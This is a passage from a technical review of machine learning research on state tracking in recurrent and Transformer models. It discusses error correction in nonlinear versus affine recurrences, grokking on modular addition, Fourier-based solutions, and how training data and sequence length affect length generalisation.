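In this experiment, the comparison between the token-gated and state-gated RNNs comes closest to changing only the nonlinearity. It still does not isolate error correction, because a state-dependent gate also increases what the layer can represent.

The token-gated RNN is also the main exception, since its two-layer version reached 1,000 on S_3. That was the best of three seeds, however. With the same settings, the mean over the seeds was 467 and the standard deviation 462, which implies that the other two runs reached only 200. The two-layer version on Z_2 varied almost as much, with a mean of 300 against a best of 700. The tanh and state-gated RNNs reached 1,000 with all three seeds on every group and at both depths. The nonlinear models are therefore more reliable as well as better at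 their best. (One entry must be wrong, since the simplified AUSSM's mean on Z_2 with one layer, 500, is higher than its reported best of 300.)

The exact lengths at which affine models fail also depend on the training procedure. On Z_6, one-layer AUSSM reached length 940 in Shakerinava and colleagues' experiment but 200 in Chung and colleagues' experiment, even though the second closely followed the first.

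### What happens to injected noise

To observe the correction directly, Chung and colleagues ran each one-layer S_3 model twice on the same 200 sequences. In one run, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the state at step 20. They then measured the distance between the two runs' states as a multiple of the original disturbance.

| Model | Step of measurement | Remaining error (median) |
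|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Mamba, range [−1, 1] | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 400,000,000,000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 0.00004 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 0.000005 |

The two nonlinear models removed almost all of the disturbance, most of it within tens of steps. In Gated DeltaProduct, the error fell only to 0.44 of its original size.

The size of the error alone does not show whether a model has corrected it. The original Mamba shrank the error to about a quarter, but it never learned S_3, and the decay that shrinks errors also shrinks what the model has stored. The token-gated RNN still answered at least 90% correctly at length 500, although the disturbance had grown by a factor of about 400 billion. Its matrix W expands the state at each step, so the distances between the correct states grow as well. The identity for affine maps suggests that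 the error should be measured relative to those distances.

### From spreading states to wrong answers

Chung and colleagues therefore measured the spread of the states relative to the distance between clusters. At each step they applied the model's readout matrix to the hidden states, clustered the results by the member of S_3 they represented, and calculated the centre of each cluster. The ratio q is the average distance of a state from its own centre, divided by the smallest distance between two centres. While q is below one half, a state at the average distance is still nearest to its own centre.

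In Mamba and Mamba-3, q was above one half from the start of the longer tests. In Mamba with the range [−1, 1], the token-gated RNN and Gated DeltaProduct, q started lower and rose. In the two nonlinear models, it stayed below one half throughout.

The step at which q first stays above one half should then predict how long the model remains accurate. Across 107 training runs on S_3, the logarithms of the predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.87. The models typically failed somewhat later than predicted, at a median q of 0.97, when the spread was about as large as the smallest distance between centres. Thresholds from 0.5 to 4 gave almost the same correlation, but a threshold of 0.25 reduced it to 0.32.

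This result supports the idea of a gradual loss of separation, but it is weaker evidence for the theorem than it appears from the number. The groups overlapping and the model answering wrongly are almost the same event, so the two lengths would be related whatever caused the spread. The measurement also requires running the model on the long sequences first. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the drift from a trained model's weights, so they could not directly test their formula for the failure length.

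In Mamba with the range [−1, 1] and the token-gated RNN, most of the early spread lay in directions that do not separate the symbolic states, but the spread in the separating directions overtook it near the length at which each model failed. The nonlinear models kept the spread small in the separating directions and allowed more in the others.

### Why parity is a weak test

Five of the affine models in the table reached length 1,000 on Z_2 (parity) with one layer, but all five did much worse on Z_6. Parity has two states, and a single flip exchanges them. An error in the flip changes sign each time, as in the example with 1.1 and −0.1, and the answer stays correct as long as the error is smaller than half the distance between the states. Success on parity at length 1,000 therefore shows that errors stayed small, but the model may still be unable to correct them.

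States on a circle move closer together as their number grows, so the margin shrinks. Using more dimensions gives them more room. Chung and colleagues prove that if the centres of n groups lie within a distance B of their mean and span r dimensions, the smallest distance between two centres is at most

2B / (n^(1/r) − 1).

For 60 states, this bound is 0.30B in two dimensions and 1.58B in five. The number of states alone therefore does not determine how long an affine model remains accurate.

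### Which nonlinear functions correct errors

Chung and colleagues also trained a one-layer RNN on S_3 with different functions φ in the update h_t = φ(W h_(t-1) + U x_t + b).

| Function | What it does | Length reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the update affine | Failed |
| LayerNorm | Subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation | Failed |
| Sphere projection | Divides the vector by its length | Failed |
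| tanh | Flattens large values in each coordinate | 1,000 |
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with 0 | 1,000 |
| Maximum or minimum | Takes the larger or smaller of the state's term and the token's term in each coordinate | 1,000 |
| GroupSort | Sorts the coordinates in pairs | 1,000 |

The functions that work can treat some directions differently from others, depending on the state. ReLU, for example, removes an error in any coordinate where its input is negative both with and without the error. If the error moves the input from −0.3 to −0.2, the output is 0 in both cases. The maximum removes an error in the state's term wherever the token's term is larger.

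Normalisation mostly rescales the whole vector. Suppose the correct state is a point on a circle of radius 1, and a disturbance has moved it to radius 1.1 and turned it by 10 degrees. Sphere projection restores the radius but leaves the 10-degree rotation, which is the part of the error that could change the answer. Chung and colleagues describe their explanation for these failures as an intuition and do not claim a proof.

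Normalisation can correct some errors. A matrix that doubles the first coordinate, followed by projection onto the circle, moves nearby directions towards (1, 0) or (−1, 0). This is enough to store one bit, but S_3 has six states. The affine and tanh versions also had the full search over settings, while each of the other functions had only one setting and three seeds. The successes are convincing, but the two failures could be partly due to poor settings.

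### When slow drift is good enough

The theorem does not give a length at which an affine model must fail, and a model that drifts slowly enough can be correct on every input it receives. For Z_6 the margin is 30 degrees, so a rotating model that must stay correct for 1,000 tokens can have a systematic error of at most 0.03 degrees per token. For a million tokens, the limit is 0.00003 degrees.

The trained angle that Liang and Song examined in Mamba-3 was off by 0.22 degrees. If that error were repeated at every token, it would add up to the 30-degree margin after about 136 tokens, and Chung and colleagues' one-layer Mamba-3 failed on Z_6 between 100 and 200 tokens. These are different models trained on different tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that ordinary training leaves errors large enough to cause such failures.

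An orthogonal transition preserves the length of a vector, but the angle can still drift. In AUSSM, for example, nothing corrects a wrong angle. Without orthogonality, the length can drift too. Grazzi and colleagues trained a model with one unrestricted 32 × 32 matrix per token on permutations of five objects. The model can represent every permutation, but its accuracy sometimes fell quickly beyond a certain sequence length, probably because the matrices stretched or shrank parts of the state.

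Some transitions avoid the problem because they introduce no error. In Grazzi and colleagues' construction for permutations, the state starts as the list of whole numbers 1, 2, …, n, and each token only rearranges it. Computers store small whole numbers exactly, so the state stays exact at any sequence length. Training would have to find these exact matrices, or come very close. Fujii and Yamakita's reflection model, in the version without rotations, came close on S_5 with swaps and had perfect accuracy at eight times the training length in all five runs.

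Rounding can also help, since it is a nonlinear function of the state. Suppose a parity model starts with a state of 1 and multiplies it by −0.999 at each 1 in the input. In exact arithmetic, the state shrinks to 0.37 after 1,000 ones. If the program stores the state in bfloat16 after each step, it rounds −0.999 to −1, because the nearest other value is −0.996, and the state alternates between 1 and −1 indefinitely. However, rounding does not restore a state that has already shrunk. A state of 0.996 stays at that size, because multiplying it by −0.999 gives −0.995, which rounds to −0.996. In 32-bit floating point, the same effect removes only errors smaller than about 0.00000003.

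Group tasks are also an unusually hard test of drift, because none of their tokens resets the state. In tasks with resets, an affine model can erase the accumulated error by overwriting its old state. Chung and colleagues therefore do not conclude that affine models are unsuitable for sequence modelling in general.

The ability to correct errors also does not ensure that training will find a solution. The nonlinear RNN in Shakerinava and colleagues' experiment failed on Z_60, although it can represent the task. When training succeeds, the reliable results at 1,000 tokens are a good reason to include some nonlinear updates, and parallel training methods have made these updates faster to train. Chung and colleagues suggest combining affine layers with nonlinear ones. The xLSTM results show that such a combination can perform worse than its nonlinear part alone: the network with one layer of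 each kind solved parity but scored 0.60 on arithmetic without brackets, with a reported error of 0.4.

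## Grokking on modular addition and what it shows about recurrence

The most detailed studies of how trained networks do modular arithmetic have them add only two numbers modulo a prime p, rather than keep a long running sum. There are p² pairs (a, b), or 12,769 for p = 113. The network trains on a random fraction of the pairs and is tested on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol with no digits or built-in order, so the network has to learn how the symbols are related from the training sums.

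In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on tables of this kind and found that it could start to generalise long after it had memorised its training examples. Their most extreme example was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network answered almost all the training examples correctly before step 1,000. Its test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

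The delay is typical of training sets that are only just large enough. With more data, training and test accuracy rise together. For the composition of permutations in S_5, with around 25–30% of the table available, removing 1% of the training data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

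### Numbers as angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) explains how such a network adds. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the input pairs for addition modulo 113. The model soon fitted the training pairs, and its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

The network places the numbers around a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 360ka/p degrees. With p = 7 and k = 1, each unit is 51.4 degrees, so 3 and 6 have the angles 154.3 and 308.6 degrees. These add up to 462.9 degrees, which is the same as 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. This matches the arithmetic, since 3 + 6 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7.

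The network represents each angle α by cos α and sin α, so it cannot simply add the angles. It uses the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

In the example, (−0.90, 0.43) and (0.62, −0.78) combine to give (−0.22, 0.97), the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees. This step is hard because it requires products, and a purely linear network cannot multiply one input by another. The Transformer computes the products in its attention and feed-forward layers. The readout then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(360k(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

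| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough in principle, but a second widens the correct answer's lead considerably. At frequency 2, the numbers lie around the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the correct answer has different neighbors. Adding the scores from both frequencies raises its lead over the next-highest score from 0.38 to 1.60. The benefit is greater for large p. With p = 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only 0.0015.

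The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. Removing these frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, for p = 31, changing the learning rule can spread the computation over more frequencies.

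The rotating recurrences described earlier rely on the same two identities.

### Why generalisation comes late

To follow the solution during training, Nanda and colleagues measured the loss with only the five key frequencies present and again with only those frequencies removed. The network first memorised the training pairs. The Fourier solution then grew gradually while test accuracy still looked flat. Test accuracy finally jumped when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, removed what remained of the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes three stages, with weight decay pruning the frequencies the solution does not need.

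Many explanations of the delay are based on weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises one of them as a difference in speed. Early in training, the gradient of the training loss is much stronger than the weight decay, so the network quickly fits its examples. The weak but steady pull towards smaller weights begins to matter only after that. Varma and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network eventually settles on the general solution because it achieves the same fit with smaller weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that their account correctly predicted two further effects: "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised stops doing so when trained further on too few examples, and "semi-grokking", a delayed rise to only partial test accuracy.

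*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the ratio of the memorising weights' size to the generalising weights' size. Multiplication modulo 97 required larger memorising weights than addition did and took about 3.5 times as long to grok, as the formula predicts, but the formula does not explain why the weights were larger. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 is the same task as addition modulo 96 with the symbols renamed, and pairs of non-zero numbers make up about 98% of the multiplication table.

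Weight decay cannot be the whole cause of grokking, because Power and colleagues' division example grokked without it. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without regularisation. Other explanations concern the network's features. According to *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), the network may first fit the data with features that barely change from their random starting values, and learn useful features only later.

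Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) revise this account in *Two Speeds of Learning* by treating the readout (the final linear layer) separately from the rest of the network, which produces the representation. At points throughout training, they fitted a new regularised readout to the current representation, using the same training examples, and compared its accuracy with the network's own. They also measured how well the representation separated the different answers. On modular addition, permutations in S_5 and a parity task, the representation improved gradually from early on, while the readout adapted faster and fitted the training examples. The representation can therefore improve steadily while the test curve stays flat. They do not count a reported case of grokking on images of handwritten digits as genuine, because they found that unusual training settings had first damaged the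 representation.

Researchers still dispute the cause of grokking. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes it to a mismatch between the training and test losses as functions of the weights, and the title of *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) states a similar claim.

The delay is also weak evidence of which solution the network ends up with. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) compared networks that grokked modular addition with networks that learned it steadily, and found that both learned Fourier features. Its measure of how much each neuron concentrates on a few frequencies averaged 0.43 in the networks that grokked and 0.53 in those that learned steadily.

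### A recurrent network with six frequencies

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) found the Fourier solution in a classical RNN. The network had one tanh layer with 256 state coordinates and read three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and reached zero test loss after about 4,000 epochs. Rangamani does not report when it fitted the training pairs, so the length of any delay is unknown.

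The same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the input weights, the hidden states and the output weights. After the last token, the hidden state matched the cosines and sines of the summed angles with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. The output weights had 12 significant components, two for each frequency. Training on up to 70% of the input pairs gave the same kind of solution, with six to eight frequencies.

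Rangamani then removed frequencies from the trained network. Removing any single one left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, because the remaining frequencies were enough to determine the answer. Removing them cumulatively lowered accuracy much more.

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 100 | 100 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 6.2 | 0.885 |

The last figure is 1/113, the accuracy of guessing. The results are good evidence that the network relies on these frequencies to add two numbers, but Rangamani tested only such sums, so the results do not show that the network's recurrence could keep rotating the state through a long sequence.

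### Mamba and the LSTM on the same table

In the closest available comparison, Mamba did better than the LSTM, the opposite of what we would expect if nonlinear recurrence made modular addition easier to grok. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained four-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97 for 10,000 epochs, with seven amounts of weight decay and ten random seeds for each. The results table gives the number of runs out of ten that grokked at each setting. Its first column covers the two smallest amounts of weight decay, at which no runs grokked.

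| Weight decay | 0.006 or less | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Mamba | 0 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Mamba grokked in 46 of 70 runs and the LSTM in 22. However, every run of both models succeeded with enough weight decay, so the totals mainly reflect which amounts Verma tested. The LSTM also had eight times as many parameters (7.68 million against 0.96 million), and Verma does not propose a mechanism for the difference in results. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) is another reason for caution, because weight decay and training stability mattered more than architecture in its controlled comparisons of feed-forward networks and Transformers.

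No published experiment seems to have compared linear and nonlinear recurrence by training otherwise identical networks on the modular addition table.

Two informal experiments posted online also report grokking in recurrent models, but both changed the architecture. One trained a minimal version of Mamba to decide whether a + b is divisible by a large prime p. This is easier than finding the remainder, because only one pair in p has a sum divisible by p, and a model that always answers no is almost always right unless the data are balanced. The minimal model also left out much of Mamba's structure. Its description suggests that the gate depends nonlinearly on the previous state, in which case the model was not a linear recurrence. The analysis tracked the gates during training but did not identify a method of addition.

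The other experiment used very strong weight decay to train an LSTM on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, with ReLU(c_t) in place of the usual output formula. The trained network barely used its gates. Setting the input and output gates to 1 and the forget gate to a constant did not reduce test accuracy. With its gates fixed, the LSTM was close to a much simpler network that looks up one vector for a and another for b, adds them, applies a ReLU and reads out the answer with a linear map. This simplified network was only about 5% less accurate than the full LSTM. The vectors were periodic, as in the Fourier solution.

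### Why two numbers do not test a recurrence

The simplified LSTM is a feed-forward network. A linear recurrence with a fixed transition matrix can take the same form. If it starts at zero, its state after two tokens is

h_2 = A b(x_1) + b(x_2),

which is one vector that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. A nonlinear decoder can do the rest, so even S4, which cannot track parity over long inputs, could represent the whole table. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) demonstrates grokking in a simple network with no recurrence.

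The plain total is also much less of a problem here than in a long running sum. Two numbers from 0 to 112 add up to at most 224, so the decoder only has to subtract 113 once if the total is 113 or more. After 1,000 numbers, the total can reach 112,000, and the remainder may have wrapped around up to 991 times.

Mamba may not even need its recurrence to bring the two numbers together. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) points out that a nonlinear convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the recurrence. In Verma's Mamba, this convolution covers four tokens, enough for the two numbers and a token that marks the answer position. The later layers can then complete the sum.

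A model can therefore succeed on the table and still fail on long sequences. The theorem by Sarrof and colleagues shows that the original Mamba cannot keep a running sum modulo 97 at every length, and Grazzi and colleagues found that it fails in practice even modulo 2. Transformers also generalised on the two-operand table for S_5 in Power and colleagues' experiments, but by Merrill and colleagues' argument, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers probably cannot track S_5 over sequences of every length.

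### From two numbers to many

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) extend the task to combining k elements of a group and ask how large a network must be to do this. The required size depends strongly on whether the network can reuse intermediate results.

For a sum of k numbers, the cosine of the total angle expands into products of k sines and cosines. A two-layer network has only one nonlinear step in which to form these products. For two factors, it can use squares:

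z_1 z_2 = [(z_1 + z_2)² − (z_1 − z_2)²] / 4.

Each square contains unwanted terms as well as the product, and the subtraction cancels them. For k factors, the hidden units apply a k-th power instead, and cancelling the unwanted terms takes 2^(k−1) combinations of signs. For the group Z_p, where p is an odd prime, Marchetti and colleagues' construction uses (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) hidden units for each of the (p − 1)/2 distinct frequencies. They prove that this exponential growth in width is in general unavoidable for two-layer networks of this kind. In 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups, the width needed to learn the task fully grew in line with the formula, though narrower networks sometimes found good partial solutions.

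An RNN avoids this growth by adding one number at a time. Marchetti and colleagues build it from the network that adds two numbers. At each step, the recurrent matrix recovers the sum so far from the hidden units and supplies it as the first input, and the next number in the sequence is the second. A deep feed-forward network can instead add the numbers in a tree, as a parallel scan does. The table gives the sizes for p = 113.

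| Numbers in the sum, k | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units in a two-layer network | 336 | 2,240 | 64,512 | 31,195,136 |
| Hidden units in an RNN | 336 | 336 | 336 | 336 |
| Additions the RNN makes in sequence | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Rounds of addition in a deep network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

In the first column, the RNN and the two-layer network are the same network, so the two-operand task cannot distinguish a recurrent solution from a feed-forward one. The task also doesn't require the network to produce the sum in a form it can take as its next input, which a running sum requires at every step. Rangamani's RNN used the same six frequencies before and after reading the second number, so its state may have had a reusable form, but only longer sums could confirm this.

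Marchetti and colleagues' RNN squares a combination of its state and the new token, so its update is nonlinear. But the saving in width comes from reusing the previous sum, not from the nonlinearity, and a linear recurrence can also reuse the sum if its transition matrix depends on the token. Multiplying the state by this matrix gives the products directly, as in the rotation construction, without unwanted terms to cancel.

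These constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Marchetti and colleagues give partial evidence that it does, from RNNs trained on pairs of cyclic groups. The networks learned the Fourier components one at a time, and their recurrent matrices became approximately block-diagonal, with each block handling one component, as in the construction. Marchetti and colleagues say that much more evidence is needed to show that training reliably finds such solutions. Their task also fixes the number of terms, so it does not test whether a network trained to add k numbers can add k + 1.

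## How training data and sequence length decide which solution is learned

A model that learns to add the next number to the current remainder can repeat this operation at every position, so it can handle sequences of any length. But the training loss depends only on the lengths in the training set, and other solutions fit those equally well. A model can store the plain total and learn the remainder of each total that appears in training. It can also learn a separate method for each number of terms. All of these solutions give the right answers on new sequences of the same lengths, so testing at those lengths doesn't show which one the model learned.

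### A tree of states that shrinks

A network can also move from one solution to another during training, as van Rossem and Saxe (2025) observed in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a one-layer ReLU RNN on the parity of every binary string of up to ten bits. At each epoch, they recorded the hidden state after each string and treated strings with the same hidden state as one state of an automaton.

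The network first fitted the training data by giving each string its own state. These states formed a binary tree, with 2,047 states for strings of up to ten bits, including the empty string. The tree gave the right answer for every training string but did not determine what should happen at an eleventh bit. States began to merge around the time the training loss reached zero. Once the remaining states led only to one another, the network suddenly generalised to all lengths, and it was still correct on strings of 10,000 bits.

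Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to the network's smoothness, which gives nearby states similar outputs. The strings 1 and 111 both have odd parity, so they need the same answer after any continuation. If the network already answers correctly after 1, moving the state for 111 closer to the state for 1 improves the answer after 111. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two states together. In their theory, two states merge only if they need the same answers after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment met this condition. Merging also requires enough data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise, the network can fit every training string and still do no better than chance on long ones.

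### How many examples each model needs

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data models need to learn running modular sums when the training and test lengths are the same. For example, the running sums of 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5 are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. They tested nine moduli from 2 to 100 and maximum lengths of 5, 10, 20 and 30, and varied the supervision, meaning the answers the model has to give in training.

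| Supervision | Required output |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0, after the last number |
| Chain of thought | 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, all after the last number |
| Aligned chain of thought | Each running sum as soon as its number arrives |

The main comparison is between a six-layer Transformer, a one-layer LSTM and a one-layer dense linear recurrence (the dense bilinear model described earlier).

They measured the minimal sample size, the smallest training set from which a model learns the task. For each size, they tried three learning rates with five random seeds each. They counted the size as sufficient if at least one of these 15 runs reached a loss below 0.0001 on new sequences from the same distribution. They searched over sizes to narrow down the smallest sufficient one. The study took more than 200,000 training runs.

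The table gives the minimal sample sizes for modulus 5 when all lengths from 2 to 20 are equally common.

| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Not learned | Not learned | 1,000 |
| Chain of thought | 1,700 | 68,100 | Not learned |
| Aligned chain of thought | 2,000,000 | 80 | 10 |

Ten examples provide about 110 labelled steps, because the sequences contain 11 numbers on average. The addition table modulo 5 has 25 entries, one for each pair of a remainder and a next number. A random set of 110 steps covers each entry about four times on average and usually includes all of them. Ten examples therefore contain nearly everything that a model applying the same step at every position has to learn. The LSTM's 80 examples contain about 880 labelled steps, and the Transformer's two million contain about 22 million.

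The dense recurrence needed 24 examples when the maximum length was 5 and 10 when it was 30, because longer sequences contain more labelled steps. The Transformer needed 671 examples at a maximum length of 5, and at a maximum length of 30 it did not learn the task from any number of examples that Ebrahimi and colleagues tried.

Chain of thought reverses the ranking because a Transformer can attend to the input and to its own earlier answers. A recurrent model has to store the whole input in its fixed-size state before it starts writing the running sums, so the size of that state limits it.

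### Linear updates and data efficiency

When every token had a label, the dense recurrence, which is linear in its state, usually needed the fewest training examples of the three models. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with sequence length. At modulus 100 and a maximum length of 5, the LSTM needed fewer examples, 13,300 against 16,100. At a maximum length of 30, the LSTM needed 28,500 and the dense recurrence 6,000.

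A model can therefore learn running sums from little data without a nonlinear update. The comparison does not show that linearity itself helps, because the models differ in other ways. The dense recurrence has a separate transition matrix for each token, which suits the task. It also has about 16.8 million recurrent weights, compared with roughly 4.7 million in the LSTM.

With outcome-only supervision, the model sees only final answers and has to work out the intermediate remainders itself. The dense recurrence then needed about 100 times as many examples for modulus 5 and lengths up to 20. It still did better than the LSTM, which learned modulus 5 at lengths up to 10 but not up to 20. The Transformer learned it only at lengths up to 5.

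Short sequences are especially useful when only the final answer is labeled, because the label for a sum of two numbers gives the result of a single step. The dense recurrence needed 3,800 examples on sequences of exactly ten numbers modulo 5, compared with 285 when the lengths ranged from 2 to 10.

### Learning from sums of two numbers

Ebrahimi and colleagues also filled some training sets with the shortest sequences first, adding longer ones only when the shorter ones ran out. At modulus 3, there are nine sequences of two numbers and 29,520 sequences of two to nine numbers. To learn all lengths up to ten with a label at every token, the dense recurrence needed 11 examples, which were all the sequences of two numbers and two sequences of three. The Transformer needed 29,700 examples, which included every sequence of two to nine numbers and some of ten.

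The dense recurrence could learn the whole task from little more than the sums of two numbers. The Transformer succeeded only when its training set was large enough to include sequences of ten, the longest length in the test. At modulus 100, the dense recurrence again needed about as many examples as there are sequences of two numbers. There are 10,000 such sequences, and it needed 10,000 examples for lengths up to 10. Although a table of two-number sums is a poor test of a recurrence, it can therefore be nearly enough to train a model that reuses the same update at every step.

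The LSTM fell between the two. At modulus 50 and lengths up to 10, it needed about 156,000 examples, more than all possible two-number and three-number sequences combined. The dense recurrence needed 2,500, the number of possible two-number sequences.

### The sharing factor

Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor to measure how much a model reuses what it learns at one length for other lengths. The factor is the sum of the minimal sample sizes of separate models, each trained and tested at a single length, divided by the minimal sample size of one model that learns all the lengths together.

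When trained with a label at every token, the dense recurrence needed 17 examples to learn sums modulo 5 at all lengths from 2 to 10. Nine separate models, one for each length, needed about 167 examples in total, so the sharing factor is 167/17, or about 9.8. A factor near 1 would mean that learning the lengths together saves no data, and a factor below 1 would mean that separate models need less.

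| Supervision | Transformer | LSTM | Dense linear recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
| Chain of thought | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Aligned chain of thought | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |

Under chain of thought, the Transformer easily learned each length when trained on it alone, but training one model on all nine lengths took more than three times as much data as training the nine separate models combined. The recurrent models shared much of what they learned between lengths under the other two kinds of supervision. The very high sharing factors for outcome-only supervision partly reflect how hard it is to learn from long sequences without any short ones.

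Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same patterns on permutations in S_5. They concluded that Transformers, and to a lesser extent Mamba, learn largely separate solutions for each length. This is expected for Mamba, since stacked diagonal layers cannot track S_5 at every length. Mamba and the dense recurrence are both linear in their state, so linearity alone does not determine how much of its solution a model reuses across lengths.

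### Perfect scores and different solutions

Ebrahimi and colleagues then took the models trained on the largest training set available in each setting and tested them on sequences twice as long as the longest in training. The table shows the results for the dense recurrence on sums modulo 5 with a maximum training length of 10.

| Training lengths | Labels | Minimal sample size | Scaled accuracy at length 20 |
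|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | Final answer | 3,800 | 0.00 |
| 2 to 10 | Final answer | 285 | 1.00 |
| 10 only | Every token | 9 | 1.00 |
| 2 to 10 | Every token | 17 | 1.00 |

In all four settings, the model learned the task at its training lengths. The settings differed only in their training data, but the model trained in the first setting did no better than guessing at length 20. This is strong evidence that in-distribution accuracy can fail to show which solution a model has learned.

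This is probably because, in the first setting, the model never has to continue from its state after ten numbers to process an eleventh. It can represent the remainders differently at each step, as long as the decoder can read the answer after the tenth. With a label at every token, the same decoder has to read the state at every step, which favours one representation throughout. Training on sequences of mixed lengths has a similar effect.

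The Transformer scored close to zero at doubled lengths in every setting, including those it had learned perfectly in training. With chain of thought, all three models failed at doubled lengths. High sharing factors generally coincided with extrapolation. However, the longest test sequences had only 60 numbers, too few to reveal the slow accumulation of error that appears in affine models after hundreds of tokens.

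### States that training never reaches

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) propose a more general explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*. Their "unexplored states hypothesis" is that recurrent models fail on long inputs because those inputs lead to states that never occurred in training. Training normally starts every sequence from a zero state and stops after a fixed number of tokens, so the model learns to use only the states that arise early on.

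Their evidence comes mostly from language models. In a small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Longer training can also make the problem worse. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters failed on long inputs only after training on more than 7.5 times the amount of text usually recommended for its size.

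They tried four ways to expose already trained models to other starting states:

| Method | Starting state | Result after 100 further training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Random numbers with a fixed spread | Helped the smallest of three models slightly |
| Fitted noise | Random numbers with the mean and spread of real final states | Helped the two smaller models |
| State passing | The final state of an unrelated sequence | Worked for all three up to 32,000 tokens |
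| Truncated backpropagation | The final state of the preceding part of the same text | Worked for all three up to 32,000 tokens |

The methods whose starting states most resembled real ones worked best, as the hypothesis predicts. State passing often made the states larger, so large values were not themselves the problem. With 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original amount, state passing extended good performance from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. On a synthetic copying task with training lengths of 50 to 100, it raised accuracy at length 300 from 0.27 to 0.47.

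Buitrago Ruiz and Gu did not test running sums, where the effect should depend on which solution the model learned. A model that stores the plain total reaches new states whenever the total exceeds those in training. A model that stores the remainder as one of five points on a circle visits all five within a few tokens and leaves them only through accumulated error. State passing would also need different labels, because each sum would start from another sequence's remainder instead of zero.

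They conclude that researchers comparing new recurrent architectures can focus on performance within the training length, since simple methods can fix extrapolation afterwards. This advice does not apply to state tracking. The original Mamba cannot solve parity at every length, whatever its starting states, because the impossibility theorem holds for all possible weights.

### Recurrence over depth

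A Transformer is also recurrent if it applies the same block of layers repeatedly to the whole sequence. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* In their task, five entities each hold a ball of a different colour, pairs of them swap balls, and the model has to give the final arrangement. They trained the models on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps, with labels only for the final arrangement. The model applied its block as many times as there were swaps.

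The table shows the percentage of sequences with all five colours correct, averaged over three seeds. A positional encoding gives a Transformer each token's position in the sequence.

| Model | Swap written as | Positional encoding | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, one layer | One token | None | 100.0 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Recurrent, one layer | One token | Standard | 100.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
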